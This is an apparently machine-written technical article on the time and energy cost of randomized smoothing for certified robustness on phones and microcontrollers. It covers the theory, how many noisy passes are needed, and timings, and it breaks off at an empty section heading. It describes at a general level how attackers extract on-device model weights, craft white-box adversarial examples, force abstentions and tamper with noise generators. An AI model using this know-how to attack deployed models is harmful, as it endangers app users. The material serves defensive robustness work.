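# The computing cost of randomized smoothing on phones and embedded devices

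## How randomized smoothing works and why it suits models whose weights may leak

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier, such as a neural network that sorts photographs into ten categories, into a second classifier whose answer provably stays the same under any small enough change to the input. The method runs the ordinary classifier on many copies of the input with random noise added, and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight version of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* and gave the two procedures that practitioners still start from. Each answer takes many runs of the network, and this extra computation is hardest to handle on phones and on microcontrollers, the small processors inside sensors and appliances.

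### Adversarial examples and extracted models

A network that does well on ordinary test images can still misclassify adversarial examples, which are images altered on purpose in ways a person doesn't notice. An attacker who has the network's weights can compute one directly. He takes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the input, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats while keeping the total change under a limit. An attacker without the weights has to create the image using a substitute model and hope that it also fools the original network.

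When a model runs on a phone, its weights ship with the app. Developers usually send every user the same package, with identical parameters, according to *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026), and off-the-shelf tools such as Apktool can unpack it. Attackers can also get the weights from memory dumps, according to *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a resulting "cross-node attack", in which someone takes one device apart, crafts adversarial examples on it, and uses them against every other device that runs the app.

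Attacks succeed far more often when the attacker has the model's weights. Many Android apps ship models in the compiled TensorFlow Lite format, which for some years looked like a modest protection because it does not support gradients. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Mingyi Zhou and colleagues (2024) presented a tool that converts compiled models into a form that does. Attacks using the converted models succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for attacks using substitute models, and their perturbations were a hundred times smaller. The conversion worked on 92.6% of 244 real-world models, according to the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026). Encryption offers limited protection. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an earlier survey by Sun and colleagues in which 41% of machine-learning apps left their models unprotected, and models could still be extracted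 from 66% of the apps that protected them. It is therefore safer for developers to assume that attackers have the weights.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Call the ordinary network the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise disturbs the input:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

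The noise is drawn independently for each input value, and its standard deviation σ is called the noise level. The running example is a 32×32 colour image, the format of the standard CIFAR-10 test set, with σ = 0.5. The image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so σ is half the brightness range and a person would find the noisy copies hard to make out. A noisy pass is one run of f on a fresh noisy copy, and p_A is the true probability that f returns the top class under this noise.

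As long as p_A is above one half, no change to the input shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the answer of g. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. R is the certified radius. It measures length in the Euclidean sense, as the square root of the sum of squared changes over all input values. The full theorem also contains the probability p_B of the runner-up class, with R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). The shorter formula sets p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which costs little because, as Cohen and colleagues observed, the votes that miss the top class tend to go to a single rival.

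A small change to the input can move the vote only a little. The noisy copies of x form a cloud of points centred on x, and the copies of an altered input x′ = x + δ form a cloud of the same shape centred a distance ‖δ‖ away. The two clouds match in every direction perpendicular to δ. Along δ they are bell curves of width σ whose centres lie ‖δ‖ apart, so they overlap heavily when ‖δ‖ is small compared with σ. Most of the points that voted for the top class before the change are then about as likely to appear after it.

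The proof makes this exact by looking for the worst base classifier that could exist. Among all functions f that return the top class with probability p_A around x, which one loses most votes when the cloud moves by δ? The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the most powerful statistical tests, gives the answer: one that puts all its errors beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Computing the vote for that function gives a lower limit for every other:

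p_A(x′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where p_A(x′) is the probability of the same class at the altered input. Setting the right-hand side to one half and solving for ‖δ‖ gives back the radius. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, reached the inequality by a shorter route, showing that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed score can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, and *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) extends the same property to networks that output features instead of classes. For σ = 0.5 the numbers come out as follows.

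| p_A at the original input | Certified radius | Lowest possible p_A after a change of length 0.25 | After a change of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 0.995 | 0.98 |

In the first row, a change of length 0.5 lies outside the radius, so the vote can fall below one half, depending on the network. Nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A alone, but a real network is rarely the worst case. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which g is robust at every distance while the formula certifies a radius close to zero.

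### Predicting and certifying

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so both procedures estimate it by sampling, and both can fail. The failure probability α is the upper limit on how often they fail. It is usually 0.001, as in the running example.

The prediction procedure returns a label:

1. Draw n noise samples, add each to the input, run f on all n copies and count the votes for each class.
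2. Take the two classes with the most votes, with counts n_A and n_B.
3. Run a two-sided binomial test on these two counts. The test gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if the two classes were in truth equally likely.
4. If that probability is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain, that is, return no answer.

With n = 100 and votes for only two classes, a split of 67 to 33 passes the test at α = 0.001 and a split of 66 to 34 does not. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − α, the procedure either abstains or returns the true answer of g. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images at n = 100 and on 1% at n = 10,000. g misclassified most of the images on which the procedure abstained at n = 100.

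The certification procedure returns a label together with a radius:

1. Run a small pilot of n₀ noisy passes, usually 100, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Draw a fresh and much larger sample of n passes, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson bound from that count. This is a lower limit on p_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
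4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The pilot has to use separate passes because a class that wins a vote tends to have had some luck in it, so reusing those votes would overstate the class's probability. The Clopper–Pearson limit is roughly the smallest value of p_A at which a count as high as the observed one would still occur more than α of the time. If 99,000 of 100,000 passes return the candidate, the limit is about 0.989 and the radius is 1.145, compared with 1.163 if p_A were known to be exactly 0.99. A smaller n lowers both the limit and the radius.

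α bounds the long-run error rate, so of many certificates issued at α = 0.001, at most about one in a thousand will be wrong, with no way to tell which. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, stresses that a confidence interval gives no assurance about any single estimate once it has been computed.

An app that needs only a label can run the prediction procedure, and its developer can run certification beforehand on a test set to measure certified accuracy, the share of test images labeled correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. To get a radius for a particular user's photograph, the device has to run certification itself.

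An attacker can also cause abstention. Suppose an image has p_A = 0.99 and a radius of 1.16, and an attacker makes a change of length 1.0. The answer of g cannot change, but the inequality allows the top class's share to fall to 0.63, and a vote of 100 passes at that share usually misses the 67 that the test requires. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a margin over its rivals. An app that uses smoothing needs a sensible response to "no answer", since an attacker may be able to produce one at will.

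### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds for any f, however inaccurate. A network trained only on clean photographs may well label images with noise at σ = 0.5 almost at random, in which case p_A is low and the theorem can certify little. The standard remedy is noise-augmented training, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to each training image, normally at the σ that the smoothed classifier will use. Cohen and colleagues found that a mismatch between the two noise levels lowered certified accuracy, and that training with too little noise seemed to do more harm than training with too much.

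Even so, smoothing lowers accuracy considerably. In their 2019 results for the running example (σ = 0.5), a smoothed 110-layer residual network classified 66% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 43% of the images, and to a radius of 1.0 on 22%. Lowering σ to 0.25 raised plain accuracy to 77%, but no images were certified to a radius of 1.0. Raising σ to 1.0 cut plain accuracy to 47%.

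Better training recovers part of this without extra noisy passes on the device. Salman and colleagues trained the same architecture on noisy copies of adversarial examples computed against the smoothed classifier. With the best σ for each radius, they certified 58% of images at radius 0.5 and 38% at radius 1.0. Their method makes training slower but does not slow the finished network.

### What the attacker may know

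The proof covers every possible change δ and every possible function f with the given p_A, and it does not assume that the weights are secret. An attacker with the weights can search for the most damaging change of length below R, but no such change alters g's answer. The guarantee therefore suits a model whose weights will eventually be extracted.

Zhang and colleagues warn that randomized networks and input transformations stop working once the attacker has a copy, because he can estimate their average behaviour locally and attack the average. In their test on a plain fully connected network, retraining was the only defence that held up. Salman and colleagues built an attack of this kind for smoothing, which averages the network's output over a batch of noise samples (up to 128 in their tests) and follows the gradient of that average. Randomized smoothing limits this attack because the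 average is itself the defended classifier, and the theorem bounds how fast it can change. The attack can still succeed on inputs that have no certificate and on changes longer than R.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that repeated attempts push the success rate against randomized defences towards 100%. Inside a valid radius, each attempt against the prediction procedure yields a wrong label with probability at most α, so a thousand attempts yield at most one on average. Zhang and colleagues' proposal, which ships a differently obfuscated model to each user, cuts the success of cross-node attacks by 49% on average. It needs far less computation at run time than a hundred passes per image, but it has no certified radius, so a better attack may still succeed.

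Even if the weights leak, the noise must stay secret. The theorem assumes that the noise is drawn independently of the attacker's choice of δ. An attacker who knows the n noise samples in advance can use an ordinary gradient attack to search for a change that flips the majority on those copies, and the theorem no longer applies. Software noise comes from deterministic generators, so anyone who knows a generator's state can predict all its later output. A seed written into the app package would leak along with the weights and would be the same on every phone. An attacker could also tamper with the generator. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered one bit in every 64 inside a generator and made the estimated robustness wrong by a factor of up to 81. The standard tests from NIST, the US standards body, did not detect the change.

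The guarantee also covers only changes within the radius. In the running example, a change of length 1.0 is enough to take one input value from black to full brightness, or to move 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255. If the attacker moves all 3,072 values by the same amount, a radius of 1.0 covers about 4.6 steps for each. A sticker over part of a road sign far exceeds this radius. Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers who control the input from those who alter the stored model or interfere with its execution. Smoothing protects only against the first group, because the theorem covers only changes to the input.

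### The cost of one answer

Both procedures spend nearly all their effort in the same loop:

total cost = n × (cost of one pass + cost of its noise) + a statistical step

For certification, n includes the pilot. Each pass runs the full base classifier once and needs one Gaussian number per input value for the noise. The running example therefore needs 3,072 Gaussian numbers per pass, or about 307,000 for a prediction with 100 passes and about 307 million for a certificate with 100,000. The statistical step is one binomial test or one Clopper–Pearson bound per input, and its computation is negligible because it does not depend on the size of the network.

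## Choosing the number of noisy passes

The base classifier and the noise generator determine how much computation one pass takes, so the number of passes, n, is what a developer can change most freely. Total computation grows in proportion to n, while the benefit grows much more slowly. The right n depends mainly on whether the device has to return only a label or a label with a radius. With the usual settings, a label alone takes 100 passes and a label with a radius takes 100,100.

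### Does the device need a certificate?

Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on a server before release takes about a billion passes. At the 15 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019, that is about 42 hours on one graphics card. Researchers often certify only 500 images, which gives a certified accuracy of 43% a margin of error of about four percentage points. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) point out in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100x Sample Efficiency* that certification must be repeated after every update of the weights.

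The device itself needs to certify a user's photograph only if something acts on the radius. For example, a door lock might accept a face only above some radius, or a sensor might forward low-radius readings to a server. The radius is centred on the image the device received, which an attacker may already have altered. If the alteration was smaller than the radius, the smoothed classifier gives the clean image the same label. An app that doesn't use the radius should run the prediction procedure instead, which takes a thousandth of the computation.

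A small n doesn't weaken the guarantee on a prediction, because α caps the chance of a wrong label at every n. With too few passes, the classifier abstains more often.

### The fewest passes that can settle a vote

The smoothed classifier can answer with the fewest noisy passes when they all agree. If two classes were equally likely, n passes would all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, since either class could be the unanimous one. This probability must be at most α. For α = 0.001, ten passes give 1/512, which is too high, and eleven give 1/1,024, so the classifier needs at least 11 passes to answer.

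An image with p_A = 0.99 gets eleven agreeing votes in eleven passes 90% of the time. With 15 passes, the test allows one dissenting vote, and the same image gets an answer 99% of the time. A fixed schedule of 12, 13 or 14 passes is worse than one of 11, because the test still requires a unanimous vote and each extra pass is another chance for a dissenting one.

Harder images need more passes. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 passes and 4% with 1,000. With 100 passes, it still labeled 65% of the images correctly.

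### An attack raises the price

A change inside the certified radius can still make the vote close, so the device needs more passes to settle it. The table shows how many passes the prediction procedure needs for a 50% and a 95% chance of returning the label. The image starts at p_A = 0.99, which gives a certified radius of 1.16 in the running example. The table uses the lowest p_A that the shifted-input inequality allows and assumes that all lost votes go to a single rival.

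| Length of the change | In the running example | Lowest possible p_A | Passes for an even chance | Passes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.990 | 11 | 15 |
| σ | 0.5 | 0.908 | 15 | 28 |
| 2σ | 1.0 | 0.628 | about 170 | about 370 |
| 2.2σ | 1.1 | 0.550 | about 1,070 | about 2,400 |

The even-chance column follows n ≈ (3.29/(2p − 1))², where p is the shifted probability and 3.29 is the two-sided normal quantile for α = 0.001. When ‖δ‖ is close to R, this becomes n ≈ 17σ²/(R − ‖δ‖)², so halving the distance to the edge of the certified radius quadruples the number of passes, and no finite n is enough for every perturbation within the radius.

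A developer can also calculate how far an attacker may push the image before the device stops answering reliably. With 100 passes, the device answers at least 95% of the time for any change up to a length of 0.84. That limit rises to 1.06 with 1,000 passes and 1.13 with 10,000, so the first 100 passes provide most of the protection against forced abstention. These figures assume the worst case, and a real network's vote may fall less.

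Without the test, the app would return whichever class leads after, say, 11 passes. On the same image, after a change of length 1.0, that label can be wrong 19% of the time, and the attacker can try again. With the test, 11 passes give a wrong label about once in 50,000 tries, and the app abstains on nearly all the other tries. Abstentions are a nuisance, but the app can detect them, unlike wrong labels.

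### The ceiling on a certificate

Certification has a harder limit. Suppose all n passes return the same class, which is the best result a device can see. The Clopper–Pearson bound is then the value of p at which n agreeing passes would have probability exactly α, so pⁿ = α and the limit on p_A is α^(1/n). The largest radius that n passes can certify is therefore

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

whatever the network and whatever the image. Cohen and colleagues derive this formula, and it explains why their curves of certified accuracy fall off a cliff at the right-hand end.

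| n | Limit on p_A when all passes agree | Ceiling | Ceiling in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in passes adds less to the maximum certified radius than the one before. If all n passes agree, roughly 6.9/n of the noise could still produce another class. Ten times as many passes cut that share to a tenth, but the tail of a normal distribution thins out so fast that the cutoff for the smaller share is only a little further from the centre. A maximum radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 passes, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

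By the formula, a radius of 0.5 in the running example needs at least 40 unanimous passes, a radius of 1.0 needs 301 and a radius of 1.5 needs about 5,100. A device that uses 100 passes per certificate cannot certify a radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.5, so the 22% certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues measured there with 100,000 passes drops to zero. Any certificate needs at least 10 unanimous passes after the pilot, which is one fewer than a prediction needs because the certificate's bound is one-sided. With 10 passes, the radius is 0.0015.

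### How much radius survives on ordinary inputs

For most images, some noisy passes vote for a different class. The next table shows the share of the ideal radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), that a device can certify when the fraction of votes for the top class is exactly p_A. The shares come from the exact Clopper–Pearson bound at α = 0.001 and are the same for every σ.

| p_A | Ideal radius in the running example | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
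|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | no certificate | 51% | 84% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 47% | 83% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 59% | 87% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 58% | 85% | 95% | 98% |

For the three easier inputs, going from 100,000 passes to 10,000 reduces the radius by only a few percent. Going from 10,000 to 1,000 reduces it by roughly another tenth, and going from 1,000 to 100 reduces it much more.

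With too few passes, inputs near the decision boundary get no certificate. To certify any radius, a device needs 66% of votes to agree at 100 passes, 55% at 1,000, about 51.6% at 10,000 and 50.5% at 100,000. An image with p_A = 0.6 reaches 66 votes out of 100 only about 13% of the time, but 1,000 passes nearly always certify it. An image with p_A = 0.51 needs about 24,000 passes for an even chance of a certificate. Its ideal radius in the running example is only 0.013, so losing the certificate would matter to few applications.

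An app that requires a particular radius loses more inputs. In the running example, a radius of 0.5 would need a p_A of only 0.841 if p_A were known exactly. With 100 passes, 95 have to agree, so images with p_A between 0.841 and 0.95 mostly fail certification at that radius. With 1,000 passes, about 88% have to agree.

Images whose leading class has less than half the votes also get no certificate, because the usual procedure treats all other classes as one and compares p_A with one half. Voráček recommends splitting α between a lower limit for the leading class and an upper limit for the runner-up, then using both in the full formula. The device already has the runner-up's count, so this takes no extra passes. In his CIFAR-10 test at σ = 1, the average certified radius rose from 0.50 to 0.61. The gain should be smaller where p_A is mostly high.

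### A formula for the loss, and how it held up

Researchers took a while to treat small sample counts as a serious option. Seferis, Burton and Kollias observed in a 2023 workshop paper that few samples are enough for non-trivial certificates, as Voráček summarises it. The 2024 paper by Seferis and colleagues turned the observation into a formula for the share of the average radius that survives:

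average radius with n passes / average radius with unlimited passes ≈ 1 − 1.64 × z/√n

Here z is the normal quantile at 1 − α/2, which is 3.29 for α = 0.001. The derivation has three steps.

1. Replace the Clopper–Pearson bound by its normal approximation, p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n).
2. Replace Φ⁻¹(p) by a simple algebraic approximation from 1982, (p^0.135 − (1 − p)^0.135)/0.1975, and keep only the first-order effect of the small reduction in p.
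3. Divide by the ideal radius. The result depends on p_A only through a factor that they treat as constant for p_A between 0.8 and 1, and this factor supplies the 1.64.

If p_A is instead spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 across the dataset, the factor is 2. The noise level σ cancels, so the relative loss should not depend on it. The formula gives 46% of the ideal radius at n = 100, 83% at 1,000 and 95% at 10,000.

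They checked it on the networks that Cohen and colleagues released, with α = 0.001, using every 20th CIFAR-10 test image and every 100th ImageNet image. The averages at σ = 0.5, the noise level in the CIFAR-10 running example, were as follows.

| n | CIFAR-10, mean radius | Share of the value at 10,000 | ImageNet, mean radius | Share of the value at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.119 | 24% | 0.148 | 20% |
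| 50 | 0.206 | 41% | 0.241 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.276 | 55% | 0.326 | 44% |
| 250 | 0.354 | 71% | 0.414 | 56% |
| 500 | 0.395 | 79% | 0.471 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.430 | 86% | 0.602 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 0.501 | 100% | 0.734 | 100% |

According to the paper's abstract, cutting the number of passes by one or two orders of magnitude commonly reduces the radius by about 20%. The paper's measurements support this for one order of magnitude. Across both datasets and all noise levels, going from 10,000 passes to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 13% to 30%, while going from 10,000 to 100 reduced it by 45% to 56%. The body of the paper also gives about 50% for the larger cut. The radii at 100,000 and 10,000 passes differ by only a few percent, so a developer can expect to lose about a fifth of the radius with a hundred times fewer passes when starting from 100,000, but not when starting from 10,000.

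They also estimate that, if p_A is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the share of images certified at a given radius falls by at most z/√n. This bound is 3 percentage points at 10,000 passes, 10 at 1,000 and 33 at 100. The measured drops, averaged over radii, were smaller. However, the loss can be much larger at individual radii, because certified accuracy is zero beyond the largest radius that n passes can certify, however well the network performs.

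### Where the normal approximation fails

The formula is inaccurate at both ends of its range. For small n, its estimates are too low. They reach zero at about 29 passes and are negative below that, but the measured average at 25 passes in the running example was 0.119. The formula also uses the two-sided quantile 3.29, although the certification procedure's one-sided bound corresponds to 3.09.

The formula is too optimistic for p_A close to 1 because it treats the factor 1.64 as constant, but the factor rises to about 2.8 at p_A = 0.999. If one of 1,000 passes returns a different class, a device keeps 76% of the ideal radius, while the formula predicts 83%. This may partly explain the 30% loss on ImageNet at σ = 0.25, where the formula predicts about 12%.

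Using the approximation to issue certificates would be a mistake because it can overstate the radius. When all passes agree, the estimated variance is zero, so the approximate lower limit on p_A is 1 and the radius is infinite. With 999 agreeing votes out of 1,000, the approximation gives 2.63σ, which is above the ceiling for that n, while the exact bound gives 2.36σ. Seferis and colleagues use the approximation for explanation and prediction but keep the Clopper–Pearson bound in their certification algorithm. A developer planning for a device can run a few hundred passes, estimate p_A, and use the formula to predict the radius that 10,000 passes would give. If passes are added after looking at the vote, a different kind of bound, called a confidence sequence, is needed to keep the error rate at α.

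### The same trade-off in vision-language models

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to models that take an image and a text prompt and write a reply. These models have no fixed list of classes, so a second model, called the oracle, sorts each reply into a category such as "harmful" or "harmless". The device adds noise only to the image and counts the replies in each category. For a robot with a short list of commands, the commands can serve as classes.

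The oracle's mistakes distort the vote. If there are two categories and the oracle flips a reply from either one to the other with probability ε, then the limit for the true categories is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), where q is the Clopper–Pearson limit computed from the oracle's labels. When q is above one half, this is never smaller than q, so a developer who knows only that ε is below one half can use q unchanged. Using q is also safer when ε is uncertain, because too large an ε would overstate the radius.

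The 2025 paper also relaxes the conditions behind the 1.64 formula, requiring only that most images have p_A above 0.7, however the values are spread within that range. In the experiment, the open model LLaVA 1.6 received harmful requests together with an image, at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, and a smaller language model, Gemma 2, judged the replies. A hundred passes gave about 60% of the average radius at 1,000 passes and about 50% of that at 10,000. Certified accuracy was around 10% lower with 80 to 100 passes than with 1,000. The measured radii at small n were again above the formula's curve, which fits the failure of the normal approximation described above. The loss from fewer passes therefore looks much the same for a large generative model as for a CIFAR-10 network, even though each pass takes far more computation.

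### Recovering some radius near p_A = 1

The Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly conservative. A vote of n passes has only n + 1 possible outcomes, so the bound can take only n + 1 values, and its true failure rate is below α for most values of p_A. The gap is largest when p_A is near 1. The bound cannot exceed α^(1/n), even when all n passes agree, so its failure rate is zero for any p_A above that ceiling.

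Voráček removes the waste with a randomized version of the bound. The device draws one extra random number W, uniform between 0 and 1, and after counting x votes takes the smallest p for which

P(more than x votes) + W × P(exactly x votes) > α

W = 1 gives the ordinary bound, and W = 0 gives the bound the device would have got with one more vote. Any other W gives a bound between the two, so the result is never lower than the ordinary bound. Voráček proves that the failure rate is exactly α for every p_A, and that no other bound with the same guarantee excludes too-low values more often.

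His smallest example has two passes and α = 0.05. The ordinary lower limits are 0, 0.025 and 0.224 for zero, one and two votes. If the true probability is 0.5, none of these limits exceeds it, so the procedure never errs and the 5% allowance goes unused. In the randomized version, the limit for two votes exceeds 0.5 whenever W is below 0.2. Two votes occur a quarter of the time, so the error rate is 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%.

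When all passes agree, the new limit is (α/W)^(1/n). At the median draw, W = 0.5, the ceiling rises from 1.50σ to 1.55σ at n = 100 and from 2.46σ to 2.50σ at n = 1,000. Running about 11% more passes would have the same effect, but this method needs only one random number. One draw in ten raises the ceiling at n = 100 to 1.70σ or more. Voráček's curves for a CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.12 show the same pattern, and the gain is largest at the end of the curve, where the ordinary bound drops sharply.

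The drawback is that W is random, so two devices with identical votes on the same image can report different radii. In about one in a thousand unanimous votes, W falls below α and the formula returns an unlimited radius, which is part of why the error rate is exactly α. An app should probably cap the reported radius. It also has to draw W once and keep it, since redrawing until the radius looks good would void the guarantee.

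### Buying radius with α or σ

A larger α raises the ceiling slightly. For a unanimous vote, the ceiling in units of σ depends only on n/ln(1/α), so moving from α = 0.001 to α = 0.01 has the same effect as running 1.5 times as many passes. At n = 100 the ceiling rises from 1.50σ to 1.70σ, and at n = 100,000 from 3.81σ to 3.91σ. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α. However, raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 allows up to ten times as many wrong certificates.

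Lowering α is a more attractive trade than raising it to save passes. Cutting α from 0.001 to one in a million only doubles the passes needed for the same maximum certified radius, and raises the minimum for a prediction from 11 unanimous passes to 21. A phone that answers 100 queries a day could return a different class from the smoothed classifier's about once every ten days at α = 0.001, and about once in 27 years at one in a million.

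The noise level has a much stronger effect. Both the radius and its ceiling are proportional to σ, so doubling σ would double every radius without extra passes if p_A stayed the same. But p_A changes because the images are noisier. The CIFAR-10 averages that Seferis and colleagues measured show how the two effects balance.

| σ | Mean radius, n = 25 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
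| 0.12 | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.238 |
| 0.25 | 0.090 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 |
| 0.50 | 0.119 | 0.276 | 0.430 | 0.501 |
| 1.00 | 0.111 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.513 |

Raising the noise level σ to as much as 0.5 can greatly reduce the number of passes needed for a given average radius. The network at σ = 0.5 reaches an average radius of 0.395 with 500 passes, slightly more than the network at σ = 0.25 reaches with 10,000. However, plain accuracy fell by 11 points between those two noise levels in the 2019 results. Raising σ to 1.0 lowers accuracy by another 19 points and adds almost nothing to the average radius, which shrinks if only 25 passes are used.

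An app with a fixed target radius r can find the lowest usable σ by dividing r by the ceiling. To certify a radius of 1.0, σ has to be at least 0.67 with 100 passes and 0.41 with 1,000. Larger images make this minimum easier to meet. Cohen and colleagues note that a high-resolution image tolerates more noise per pixel before its content disappears, so a network that works on 224×224 images can use a larger σ than one that works on 56×56 images. However, each pass on the larger images has to process 16 times as many input values.

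## Working out the time and energy on a given device

Once a developer has chosen n, they can work out the time and energy of an answer from those of one noisy pass on the device. Published times for one pass on a 32×32 image range from about 0.1 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card to 390 milliseconds on a microcontroller, even though the microcontroller runs a much smaller network. That range is too wide for a general figure to be much use, so the developer has to measure a pass on the device.

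### From one pass to a share of the battery

The calculation needs three measurements: the time of one pass, the time to generate its noise, and the extra power the device uses while it works.

1. Compile the noise-trained network for the processor that will run it, and choose a batch size. A batch is a group of inputs that the network processes together, and it has to fit in memory.
2. Time a few hundred batches, discard the first few because they include loading the network, and divide by the batch size. This gives the time per pass.
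3. Time the noise generator separately, since a slow one can take longer than the network.
4. Add the two times and multiply by the total number of passes, including the pilot if the device certifies.
5. Repeat the job for ten minutes and see whether the time per pass rises as the device warms up. If the app will run continuously, use the later figure.
6. Multiply the total time by the extra power, and divide by the energy in the battery.

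Manufacturers usually give battery capacity in milliamp-hours (mAh), which convert to joules as follows:

battery energy in joules = capacity in mAh × voltage × 3.6

A phone battery of 4,000 mAh at 3.85 V, an ordinary size, holds about 55,000 J, and the phone calculations below assume it.

The pilot takes a large share of the time and energy when n is small. With the usual 100 pilot passes, a certificate with n = 100 takes 200 passes in all. A shorter pilot is safe because the method nearly always abstains if the pilot picks the wrong class, and the chance of a wrong certificate stays below α.

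### Server timings

Most published timings come from servers. On an RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 passes. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) converts this into more than 1,500 hours for 50,000 images. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) times the standard procedure on a V100, a data-centre card, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) times it on the V100's successor, the A100. The last column gives each time divided by the number of passes.

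| Source | Card | Images and network | Passes | Time per image | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | RTX 2080 Ti | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 100,000 | 15 s | 0.15 ms |
| Voráček and Hein | V100 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 100,000 | 9.82 s | 0.098 ms |
| Lin and colleagues | A100 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 100,000 | 9.8 s | 0.098 ms |
| Cohen and colleagues | RTX 2080 Ti | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100,000 | 110 s | 1.1 ms |
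| Voráček and Hein | V100 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 8.65 s | 0.87 ms |
| Lin and colleagues | A100 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 100,000 | 123.5 s | 1.2 ms |

ViT-B/16 is a transformer that does about four times as much arithmetic per image as ResNet-50, which is why the newest card has the longest time.

Timings for the same network on the same card can differ by a factor of two. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) reports that certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-110 took 4.12 hours on an RTX 2080 Ti, or 29.7 seconds per image, compared with 15 seconds for Cohen and colleagues. A developer who plans from someone else's timing should allow for at least a twofold error.

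### Why large batches help a server

A graphics card has thousands of arithmetic units and a fixed cost for starting each operation. The time for a batch of b copies is roughly

batch time = fixed cost + b × cost per copy

so the fixed cost per pass shrinks as b grows. In the running example, one early layer of ResNet-110 produces only 16,384 numbers for a single image, too few to keep the card busy. The network performs more than 300 such operations in sequence. If starting each one took 10 microseconds, which is an illustrative figure, a single pass would take at least 3 milliseconds, about 30 times as long as the 0.098 measured with batches. With 1,000 copies in a batch, the card does a thousand times more work per start. The intermediate results for that batch take up only about 200 MB, which a server card holds easily.

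The ResNet-20 timing in the same 2021 paper shows the fixed overhead. The network took 0.825 hours for 500 images, a fifth of the ResNet-110's time, although it does only a sixth of the arithmetic. Cohen and colleagues' prediction times also suggest a fixed overhead. With 100 passes on ImageNet, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, or 1.5 milliseconds per pass, compared with 1.1 milliseconds in the long certification runs.

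Small devices gain much less from batches. On a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, one image is enough to occupy all four processor cores. Batching saves some software overhead, but a large batch doesn't fit in the processor's fast on-chip memory and has to use slower main memory, so the time per pass can rise again. A plain microcontroller runs one stream of instructions, so 100 passes take 100 times as long as one.

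### Measured times on two small boards

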